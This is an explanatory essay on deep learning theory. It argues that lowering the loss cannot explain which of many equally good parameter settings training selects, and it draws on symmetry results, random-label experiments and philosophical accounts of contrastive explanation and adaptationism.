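# Why loss reduction cannot explain which of many equally good solutions training selects

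## Training, loss and networks that fit equally well

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Most of the parameters are weights, which the network multiplies by other quantities before adding up the results. In training, a computer starts with random parameter values, calculates a number called the loss that measures how badly the network does on examples with known answers, and repeatedly changes the values a little to reduce the loss.

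For modern networks, very many parameter settings reach the same low loss, and the resulting networks can behave differently on inputs outside the training examples. Training works by lowering the loss, so people often explain a feature of a trained network by saying that the feature lowered the loss. This explains why training ended at one of these settings, but not why it ended at that one rather than another.

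### How training lowers the loss

The computer adjusts the parameters using examples called the training data, and the training loss is the average loss over them. Practitioners also keep some examples out of training, a practice that *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) describes for newcomers. The error on these held-back examples is the test error, and a network with a low test error generalizes well.

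Loss and error can be different measures, and *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), an overview of the theory, distinguishes between them. For a network that labels photographs, the training error might be the share of training photographs it labels incorrectly. That share changes in jumps, so it has no slope for training to follow. Training instead lowers a smooth loss that stands in for the error.

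The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $w$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the exact gradient requires going through every training example, and there may be millions or billions of them, according to the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*,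 treats it as an idealization of gradient descent, not a different algorithm.

Sometimes the fact that training lowered the loss almost fully explains which weights a model ends up with. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) trains a model with 8 input features on about 2,300 stars. The training and test losses stay close together as they fall. The loss has a single lowest point and gradient descent moves toward it, so the location of that point explains the model's final weights.

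### Two weights and one data point

The bowl changes shape when there are more weights than data to fix them. Take a model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ from an input $(x_1, x_2)$. (Zhao works an almost identical example.) The training data consist of one point, the input (1, 2) with the target 5. For the loss, take half the squared miss:

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$$

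Starting at weights (0, 0), the model predicts 0 and the loss is 12.5. The gradient there is (−5, −10), so a step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The prediction rises to 2.5 and the loss drops to 3.125. Each further step halves the error, and from this start the weights approach (1, 2).

But the loss is zero wherever $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, and that equation describes a whole line of weights. Three points on it:

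| Weights | Prediction on the training input (1, 2) | Loss | Prediction on the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 0 | 1 |

From each row to the next, the first weight falls by 2 and the second rises by 1. These changes cancel on the training input but not on the new input, where only the first weight affects the prediction. The three rows are only examples. The weights (105, −50) also fit the training point perfectly, and they predict 105 on the new input. Models that fit the training point are guaranteed to agree only on multiples of (1, 2).

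Adding a second data point, the input (1, 0) with the target 3, would end the ambiguity, because only the weights (3, 1) would fit both points. Without that second point, the model is overparameterized, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, use the word for models with far more parameters than training examples, and note that many networks then fit the data exactly, with zero training loss.

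The line of solutions exists before training begins. *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (2019) makes this point for models in general, noting that the set of parameter settings that fit the data depends only on the data and the model, not on the training algorithm. Zhao therefore separates the question of whether training reaches a low loss from the question of which fitting function it reaches.

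### Why real networks have families of solutions

The counting in the small example also applies to networks. Each data point imposes one equation on the parameters, and each equation normally removes one dimension from the space of solutions. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that if a network has $n$ parameters and $d$ data points, with $n$ larger than $d$, the zero-loss settings generically form a smooth surface of dimension $n - d$. With two weights and one data point, the surface has dimension 1, which is the line above. If each target consists of several numbers, each number removes a dimension, so a network with a million parameters that fits 50,000 examples with ten outputs each would still have a 500,000-dimensional surface of solutions.

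The theorem requires smooth activation functions (the fixed curves that networks apply to their internal sums). It holds "generically", meaning that the data may need a tiny change, and the surface might be empty. Cooper ruled out emptiness for certain networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are data points, but practical networks are usually narrower. In a follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects solutions to exist in much narrower networks but does not prove it.

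Networks also have equal-loss settings that the two-weight model lacks, which come from reordering neurons. A hidden layer is a row of neurons, or hidden units, between input and output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies the activation function, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged for every input, because the next layer adds the same contributions in a different order. A layer of ten neurons therefore has 3,628,800 orderings that all give the same output. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) calls any parameter change that preserves the output on all inputs a parameter space symmetry.

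Rescaling weights gives a continuous range of networks that compute the same function. The common activation function ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its input doubles its output. On the input 1, a ReLU neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 6. With weights 4 and 1.5 it also contributes 6, and on negative inputs both versions contribute zero. Multiplying the incoming weight by any positive factor and dividing the outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the contribution unchanged, and the factor can differ for each neuron. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for other popular activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Exchanging neurons works for all of them.

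Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attribute a significant portion of the redundancy in modern networks to symmetries. It can be hard to find every symmetry of a given network. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), it is not known when exchanges and scalings are the only ones, though there are no others on a part of the parameter space with positive measure.

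Spare neurons join these scattered solutions together. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, started from a network with no neuron to spare, whose zero-loss settings are isolated points, each a reordering of the others. They proved that one extra neuron per layer connects all of these points into a single surface. The route is easy to follow with two working neurons, A and B, and a spare, C, whose outgoing weight is zero:

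1. Change C's incoming weights until they match A's. The output does not move, because C contributes nothing.
2. Shift A's outgoing weight over to C bit by bit. Both neurons now compute the same thing, so only the total counts.
3. A has become the spare. Use it to take over B's job in the same way, and then use B to take over the job that C is holding.

At the end, A and B have swapped places, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout. This result covers smooth activation functions. For shallow ReLU networks in which only the incoming weights vary, *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) finds a similar jump from finitely many isolated solutions to a continuous surface of solutions.

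Every point on the surface that Şimşek and colleagues describe computes the same function. If the training data covered every possible input, the zero-loss surface would contain only such points, which Şimşek and colleagues prove for some smooth activation functions. Real training data are finite, so the zero-loss surface in Cooper's theorem also includes networks that agree on the training examples but disagree on other inputs, like the rows of the table.

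### What there is to explain

"Equally good" therefore covers three situations, and an explanation that works for one of them may be beside the point for another.

Two parameter settings can compute the same function. For example, a ReLU neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 2 and 3 gives the same output on every input as one with weights of 4 and 1.5. The only difference left to explain is in the parameters, such as why the squared weights sum to 13 rather than 18.25. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general rule that if a quantity can change while the function stays the same, it is a property of the parameter setting and not of the learned function. So a preference for small weights in training helps explain behaviour only if we also know how small weights relate to the function.

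Different functions may agree on the training data, as with the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). We then need to explain why the trained model answers 1 on the new input and not 3. The test error can also differ. The same happens with nonlinear networks on XOR, a very small problem where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) ran gradient descent from random starting points on ReLU networks with two hidden neurons. They obtained six distinct networks that solve the problem, which fall into two families that compute different functions. Both families are correct on the XOR inputs but give different outputs elsewhere. Experiments are needed to find out how much large trained networks differ in this way.

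In the last situation, networks compute the same function through different internal steps. For example, one can double two numbers and then add them, or add them and then double the sum. The answers always match, but the intermediate values do not. To compare these values, Theiss and colleagues used a representational similarity matrix, a table that records how alike the hidden neurons' responses are for every pair of inputs. Neuroscientists use the same kind of table to compare networks with brains. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero does not change a network's output, but the neuron still responds to inputs and so contributes to the table. If its incoming weights are large enough, its contribution outweighs the rest. Theiss and colleagues used this method to obtain XOR networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables.

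The freedom grows with the number of neurons. For ten typical inputs with at least nine coordinates each, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the table's correlation with any reference table arbitrarily close to 1 or −1, whatever function the network computes. These results apply to networks with one hidden layer, and they show what is possible, not what training tends to produce.

Networks that compute the same function by different steps also have different parameters, so the line between different steps and merely different parameters depends partly on what one measures. Swapping two neurons leaves the similarity table unchanged, but rescaling a ReLU neuron changes it, and one could argue about whether a rescaled neuron is a different step. Where the steps do differ, we still need to explain why the network uses the ones it does, even though the difference doesn't show up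 in test error. This matters to anyone who inspects a network's insides to find out what it is doing.

In each situation, the solutions being compared have equal loss, so a difference in loss cannot explain why training reached one rather than another. The outcome might depend on another quantity that training also minimizes, on one kind of solution being more numerous, on chance, or on the starting point and the path training took from it. A further question is what an answer must contain to count as an explanation.

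## From the need for inductive bias to networks that can memorize anything

Computer scientists knew long before modern networks that fitting the examples does not determine what a learner should predict on other inputs. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner also needs what he called a bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and Desjardins's 1995 survey). This is now usually called inductive bias.

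### Counting the rules that are left

A small case shows why Mitchell thought a bias was necessary. Suppose a learner has to predict whether a lamp is on from the positions of the three switches that control it. The switches have eight settings, and a rule assigns "on" or "off" to each one, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The learner sees two examples, one with every switch down and the lamp off, and one with only the first switch up and the lamp on.

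These examples leave 64 possible rules. For each of the six unseen settings, 32 of those rules predict "on" and 32 predict "off". More examples don't break the tie for the settings still unseen. After seven examples, two rules are left, and they give opposite predictions for the eighth setting.

If the learner considers only rules in which at most one switch matters, it has eight candidates, and only "the lamp follows the first switch" fits both examples. The learner can now make a prediction for all six unseen settings, because of a restriction that came from outside the data. That restriction can be wrong. If the lamp is really on when exactly one switch is up, the two examples would look the same, and the learner would get five of the six remaining settings wrong.

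David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) generalizes the tie. If every possible true rule, or target function, is equally likely, and errors are counted only on inputs outside the training data, then all learning algorithms have the same average error. For the lamp, making all 256 rules equally likely amounts to tossing a fair coin for each setting, so the settings the learner has seen carry no information about the others.

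Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that naturally occurring data strongly tend to have patterns with short descriptions, so one method can do well on many of the problems people care about. The no free lunch theorem still matters because it means that a learner's success depends on how well its bias matches the problem, and fitting the training data doesn't ensure a good match.

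### The classical answer: keep the class small

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of generalization, asks when a low training error is a reliable sign of a low error on new data. It assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from the same source. Wilson uses a bound that shows the idea. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ in a countable collection satisfies

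$$\text{true error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $P(h)$ is a weight chosen for each rule $h$ before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to 1. The simplest choice gives every rule the same weight, so only the number of rules matters. With 10,000 examples, a million rules and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.03, and the true error is at most 3 percentage points above the training error. With $2^{10{,}000}$ rules, enough to give the 10,000 examples every possible yes-or-no labelling, the square root is about 0.59, and the bound is useless because a coin toss has an error of 0.5.

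For infinite classes of rules, theorists replace the count with a measure of capacity, roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that training error is a reliable guide to error on new data for every rule in a class at once, whatever the source of the data, exactly when the capacity is finite. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. They stress that this theorem concerns the class, so a small class of complicated rules gets the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

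A class can also be too small to contain a good rule. The usual compromise is to allow a large class and penalize complexity, which is called regularization. Weight decay, for example, penalizes large weights. Either way, the learner's designer chooses the preference explicitly, through the class of rules or the penalty.

### Networks that improve after they fit

If network size controlled capacity, then enlarging a network past the point where it fits the training data should make it generalize worse. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) tested this prediction in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, using networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet test error kept falling as the networks grew larger, even when they had more weights than training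 examples.

To test whether larger networks did better only because they could express the true pattern better, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label in the data with its prediction. Any network at least as large could then express the pattern exactly, but test error still fell as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit the training data perfectly, even when 5 percent of the labels were randomized.

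They concluded that capacity was being controlled in some other way, and suspected that the optimization favored solutions of low complexity, perhaps ones with small weights, though they didn't know which notion of complexity was the right one. They also asserted that the vast majority of solutions with zero training error in a large network would predict new data very badly. Their experiments did not test that claim, and Wilson holds the opposite view, that solutions that generalize well take up far more of the parameter space than those that don't.

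### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the classical answer more severely. They trained each of several standard image-recognition networks twice, once on the true data and once on a copy with every label replaced by a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck". They kept the network, the optimizer and the training settings the same. With random labels, a network can learn nothing that would help it classify new images.

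Training did not stall. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with weight decay and data augmentation off. The training set has 50,000 images, and random guessing gets 10 percent right. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two are fully connected networks, one with three hidden layers and one with a single hidden layer, all of 512 units.

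| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, 3 layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Plain, 1 layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The networks also fitted images whose pixels had been shuffled or replaced with noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a share of the labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly whatever the share, and test error rose steadily toward 90 percent as the share grew. So the networks learned whatever pattern was left and memorized the rest. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network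 reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels and 0.11 percent test accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only $2n + d$ weights can match any labels on $n$ distinct data points with $d$ input numbers each. The proof orders the points along one direction and gives each point a neuron that switches on just before it. The first point activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on, so one can set the outgoing weights in order, each correcting one more label without changing the outputs for earlier points. For their CIFAR-10 experiments, with 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network has about 16 times as many. The theorem guarantees only that weights that memorize the data exist, so the experiments were needed to show that ordinary training finds them.

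Zhang and colleagues tested the remaining classical explanation, that explicit regularization made the networks generalize, by switching three kinds on and off: weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as random crops) and dropout (blanking out random parts of a layer during training). On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network classified 89.05 percent of test images correctly with random crops and weight decay, and 85.75 percent with neither.

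Regularization had a larger effect on ImageNet. Test accuracy was 77.84 percent with all three regularizers and 59.80 percent with none. Data augmentation alone raised it to 72.95 percent, so most of the gain came from altering the data. The 18-point loss matters a great deal in practice, and the unregularized network had a gap of nearly 40 points between training and test accuracy. But 59.80 percent is still about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 categories, and neither a small function class nor a regularization penalty explains it. Regularizers also did not reliably prevent memorization. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 percent of random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

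**Why the classical answer failed.** In the two runs of the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Only the labels differed, so any quantity that depends on the architecture alone, such as VC dimension, has the same value in both runs and can't explain the difference. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes, can't explain it either, because its definition ignores the labels.

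Counting only the functions that training can reach, rather than all those the network can express, does not make the network's capacity low. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, if the reachable class were simple, the network could not have fitted random labels. The theorems still hold, since they guarantee generalization when capacity is low and do not predict failure when it is high. But the experiment shows that they cannot explain why these networks generalize.

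### Perfect fit without harm

Statistics textbooks had taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, falling while the model captures real patterns and rising as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that in neural networks and several other methods, test error can fall again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, a pattern called double descent. Wilson traces earlier reports of it back to at least 1989. During the second descent every model fits the training data perfectly, so differences in training error cannot explain the improvement.

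In benign overfitting, a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. Suppose a tenth of all labels are wrong at random. No predictor can then have a true error below 10 percent, but a model that fits every training label has a training error of zero. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the gap between the two errors can't shrink below 10 points however much data one collects, so no guarantee of a small gap can apply. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, analyse cases, mostly linear models, where the fitted function splits into a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise at the training points and does little harm between them. They conjecture that deep networks work similarly.

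### A soft preference over a large class

Wilson thinks that much of the astonishment was misplaced. His central example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power, trained on

$$\text{data fit} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of the $j$th power. The penalty grows with the power, so the polynomial uses high powers only where the data force it to. If the points lie on a line, the result is close to a line. If they are pure noise, the polynomial can still pass through all of them. It therefore behaves like the networks of Zhang and colleagues, and nobody finds it mysterious. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it favours some solutions without forbidding any.

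Wilson argues that the older theory can handle this too, if one stops giving every rule the same weight. In the bound above, with the class of $2^{10{,}000}$ rules, a rule with a weight of one in a million again has a true error within 3 points of its training error, however many other rules there are. A natural scheme gives more weight to rules that a computer can store in fewer bits. One can then train a network, compress it, and put the file size into the bound. Wilson cites a result of this kind that caps the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A network that has memorized random labels won't compress well enough to get a useful cap, so this method, unlike VC dimension, gives different bounds for real and random labels.

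Wilson therefore agrees with Zhang and colleagues about which classical measures fail, but they differ over whether the theory needed to be rethought or only better understood. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a harder objection. The compression bound is tight only when the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible, which rests on an assumption about the data. Which rules count as simple also depends on the language used to describe them. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties a single model's simplicity to good prediction the way capacity theorems do for classes of models.

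Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference into the quantity that training minimizes, but a network trained without regularizers has no such explicit preference. A bound that gives better guarantees for compressible solutions doesn't explain why training finds one. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, treat that kind of question as the field's main concern. They are optimistic but describe present understanding as primitive. They write that networks train and generalize better than classical theory can guarantee, and that they develop structured internal representations that recur across tasks. Wilson also lists representation learning among the things that set networks apart. A bound on test error doesn't explain those representations.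 Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to understanding, since researchers can record every weight at every step but the interaction of architecture, data and learning rule is hard to follow.

### Where the preference can be

Once a network can fit any labels, a low training loss is not enough to tell whether it has found the pattern or memorized its examples. Something else determines which solution training selects, and if the loss has no penalty term, the candidates are the architecture, the data and the training procedure.

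Zhang and colleagues' results show that architecture matters. The small Inception network and the plain three-layer network have about the same number of parameters, and both reached 100 percent training accuracy on the true labels without regularizers. The Inception network then classified 85.75 percent of test images correctly, while the three-layer network classified 52.39 percent correctly. The random-label runs show that the data matter as well, because the same architecture and procedure produced a useful network from true labels and a useless one from random labels.

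Unlike those two comparisons, the model with two weights and one data point isolates the training procedure, because the architecture and the data stay fixed. Gradient descent reaches (1, 2) from a start at (0, 0), but it stays at (5, 0) if it starts there, because the loss is already zero.

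## Why equal loss leaves the choice between two solutions unexplained

In the model with two weights and one data point, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at the weights (1, 2). If someone asks why it ended there, the usual answer is that those weights bring the loss to zero. That is true, but it is just as true of the weights (3, 1), which give a different prediction on the new input. The same trouble comes up for any two solutions A and B, and a short argument sets it out:

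1. Training ended at A, and B is another solution with the same loss.
2. A cause explains why training ended at A rather than B only if it marks a difference between the two outcomes.
3. Lowering the loss marks no such difference, because a run that ended at B would have lowered the loss just as far.
4. So the fact that training lowered the loss does not explain why it ended at A rather than B.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it must dispute a premise. Premise 2 is a general claim about explanation that philosophers have debated without neural networks in mind.

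### What "rather than" asks for

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and philosophers call the "that" the foil. The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that a cause can explain an outcome relative to one foil but not another. Suppose Johnson wins a race after taking steroids. The steroids explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, who took none. They don't explain why Johnson won rather than Williams, who also took them, even though they helped Johnson run fast.

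Lipton proposes looking for a cause of the outcome that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. He calls this the difference model and bases it on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the reasoning behind controlled experiments, in which researchers compare two similar cases, only one of which shows the effect, and look for the cause among the other differences between them.

Suppose training ends at solution A, and solution B has equally low loss. "Training lowered the loss" is a good explanation of why training ended at A rather than at a network that guesses at random. It doesn't explain why training ended at A rather than B, because training would also have lowered the loss if it had ended at B.

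Lipton admits that his model is incomplete. It works smoothly only when both cases actually happened, as with two runners in a race, and has trouble when the foil never happened. Networks suit the model well because a researcher can train the same architecture from two random starts and get both A and B. Lipton thinks the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself in a world where things went differently. Researchers can do this with a network by rerunning the training program with one setting changed, though it is impossible with a patient. A harder problem for networks is that two random starts differ in every weight, and Lipton leaves open what an explanation should cite when there are many differences.

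In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis gives a rival account that compares the actual history with the one the foil would have had. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also among the causes of the trip. But it would equally have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

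Lipton takes this to mean that we should cite a cause of the outcome that would not have been a cause of the foil, and he objects that this test is too easy to pass. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass, because it would have been a cause of his going to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

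The objection matters for networks because, on that reading of Lewis, the loss might explain why training ended at A rather than B. The particular loss-lowering steps on the way to A were causes of ending at A and would not have been causes of ending at B. But the route to B would have had loss-lowering steps of its own, as in the case of the two invitations. Lewis's own wording is stricter than Lipton's paraphrase. He rules out information that would also have applied to the alternative, and "training lowered the loss" would have applied to B too. So on either account, the loss seems not to explain why training ended at A rather than B.

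One might reply that if A and B are equally good, there is nothing to explain. The best version of this reply comes from Lewis, who holds that we can explain a chance event by describing its causes, but never why a chance process gave one outcome rather than another, because the history before either outcome would have been the same.

When one training run reaches solution A and another reaches B, one can usually point to their starting weights as a difference. A network's random starting weights normally come from a fixed calculation that begins with a number called the seed, so two runs with different seeds differ from the first step. There may well be no interesting answer to why the researcher used a particular seed, and some contrasts aren't worth asking about, such as why two interchangeable neurons ended up in one order and not the other. But someone who thinks the choice between A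 and B needs no explanation has already agreed that the loss doesn't explain it.

### Near-ties and the way down

Networks have exact ties everywhere, because swapping neurons or rescaling ReLU weights gives another setting with the same loss, and Cooper's theorem gives whole surfaces of zero-loss settings. In practice, though, people stop training before the loss reaches zero, and two runs might end at 0.0100 and 0.0103. Exact ties between trained networks might therefore be so rare that premise 1 hardly ever applies. Perhaps the run with the lower loss ended there because its solution was slightly better.

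A's slightly lower final loss is a result of the path training took. It can't have caused training to move toward A, because gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights.

The slopes along the route are causes, however, so a better objection is that the loss can differ on the way down even if it is the same at the end. Sometimes the loss is the same on the way down too. The table follows the two-weight model from two starting points, (0, 0) and (2, −1), with a learning rate of 0.1.

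| Step | Weights, first run | Weights, second run | Loss in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 12.5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 0) | 3.125 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | (2.75, 0.5) | 0.781 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | (2.875, 0.75) | 0.195 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 0 |

The two runs have the same loss and the same gradient at every step, but one ends with a model that predicts 1 on the new input (1, 0) and the other with a model that predicts 3. Even a detailed record of the loss cannot distinguish the two runs.

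In large networks, loss curves rarely match like this. Near one starting point the loss may fall more steeply toward A, and that slope then helps cause the run to end at A, while a run that ended at B had no equivalent slope. Premise 3 should therefore be read as covering only the fact that training lowered the loss, which does not distinguish A from B. The shape of the loss around a particular starting point may distinguish them, but an explanation based on that shape is mainly about where training began and which way it went, and does not depend on how low the loss finally got.

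### The argument in biology

Biologists have had a similar dispute about natural selection. An adaptationist explains a trait by the advantage that led to its selection, and "the network does this because it lowered the loss" has the same form. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) is the best-known criticism of careless explanations of this kind.

Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that form when a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. A dome on four such arches has four spandrels, whatever the builder plans to paint there. In St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, each one holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a river figure, and the design fits so well that a visitor might think the space was made for it. Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the same mistake when they broke an organism into traits, proposed an advantage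 for each one, and explained any trait that looked less than ideal as a compromise with some other advantage.

Gould and Lewontin agreed with Darwin that natural selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. They objected that no evidence could count against the practice of explaining traits as adaptations. When one adaptive story failed, biologists looked for another, and they accepted a story if it was consistent with natural selection.

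Gould and Lewontin discuss Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males were aggressive toward the dummy and their mates the first time, and much less so later. Barash reasoned that a male has most to fear from a rival before there are eggs. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognised the dummy by the second visit, and that Barash could have checked this by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found that the males were never aggressive toward their mates. They then proposed a new advantage that would account for both results.

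Someone might find a neuron in an image classifier that responds to dogs' ears and say it is there because it helps to recognise dogs. That may be right, but nearly any such explanation would be consistent with training having lowered the loss, and a network without that neuron might have had the same loss.

Gould and Lewontin offered five alternatives to the standard story:

- A trait can spread by chance, with no selection at all. Chance also affects useful traits: a new mutation with an advantage of 1 in 1,000 has only about a 2 in 1,000 chance of ever becoming established.
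- A trait can be a side effect of selection on something else, as when body size changes and the proportions of the brain change with it.
- Selection and good design can come apart. Corals fit the currents they live in partly because the current shapes them as they grow.
- There can be several equally good adaptations to the same problem, with no advantage to explain why a population has one of them.
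- A trait can be a later use of something that was there for other reasons, like the spandrels.

Solutions with equal loss are most like equally good adaptations. Gould and Lewontin's example is *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail. On rocky, windy coasts its shells are nearly always white, thick and squat, for the usual adaptive reasons. But the snails have at least two ways of growing a white shell, two of growing a thick one and three of growing a squat one, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Which combination a population has depends on its history, and Gould and Lewontin doubted that it would be fruitful to ask, in terms of optimal design, why the snails of eastern Long Island have one and those of Acklins Island another.

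Selection explains why the shells are white, but not which of the twelve combinations a population has. This closely parallels the case of A and B, except that a biologist may have to assume the twelve combinations are equally good, while anyone can calculate a network's loss.

### Which adaptationism the argument touches

People who disagree about adaptationism often have different claims in mind. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) distinguishes three such claims and argues that none implies another.

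**Empirical adaptationism** holds that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that one can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone. The corresponding claim about networks would be that one can predict what training produces from the loss alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes a test of the biological claim proposed by Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober. Their test compares a "censored" model of a trait, which includes only selection, with one that adds influences such as chance and developmental constraints. If the censored model predicts the trait about as well, selection is enough to explain it.

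The two-weight model fails this test for the contrast between A and B. From the loss alone, we can predict that the trained model will answer 5 on the training input. We can't predict its answer on the new input, because for every possible answer, some zero-loss setting of the weights produces it. If we also know the starting weights, we can predict that answer exactly. So the argument bears on the empirical claim, but only for contrasts between solutions with equal loss. Where the loss differs a lot, it may be a very good predictor.

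**Explanatory adaptationism** is a claim about which questions matter most. Its supporters hold that the apparent design of organisms is the central question in biology and that selection is the main answer, even if selection turns out to be rare. Godfrey-Smith thinks Richard Dawkins largely holds this view. That would explain why Dawkins isn't troubled by the neutral theory, which holds that most genetic variation at the molecular level is due to mutation and chance. The equivalent claim for neural networks would be that the most important thing to explain is how well they fit their training data, and that loss reduction explains it. Equal-loss solutions don't threaten this claim, because they all fit the data. But many people most want to explain why networks do well on new inputs. Loss reduction is not a sufficient explanation for that, since the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained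 could fit both true and random labels.

**Methodological adaptationism** is the advice to look for adaptation first because doing so is a good way to organise research. Someone studying a network could likewise begin by asking what a feature does for the loss. The argument does not challenge this approach. Starting there can be sensible even if the answer is often "nothing in particular", provided that the researcher then considers other kinds of explanation instead of inventing another use for the feature. Godfrey-Smith reads Gould and Lewontin as attacking both empirical and methodological adaptationism, the latter because searching for adaptations tends to encourage such invention.

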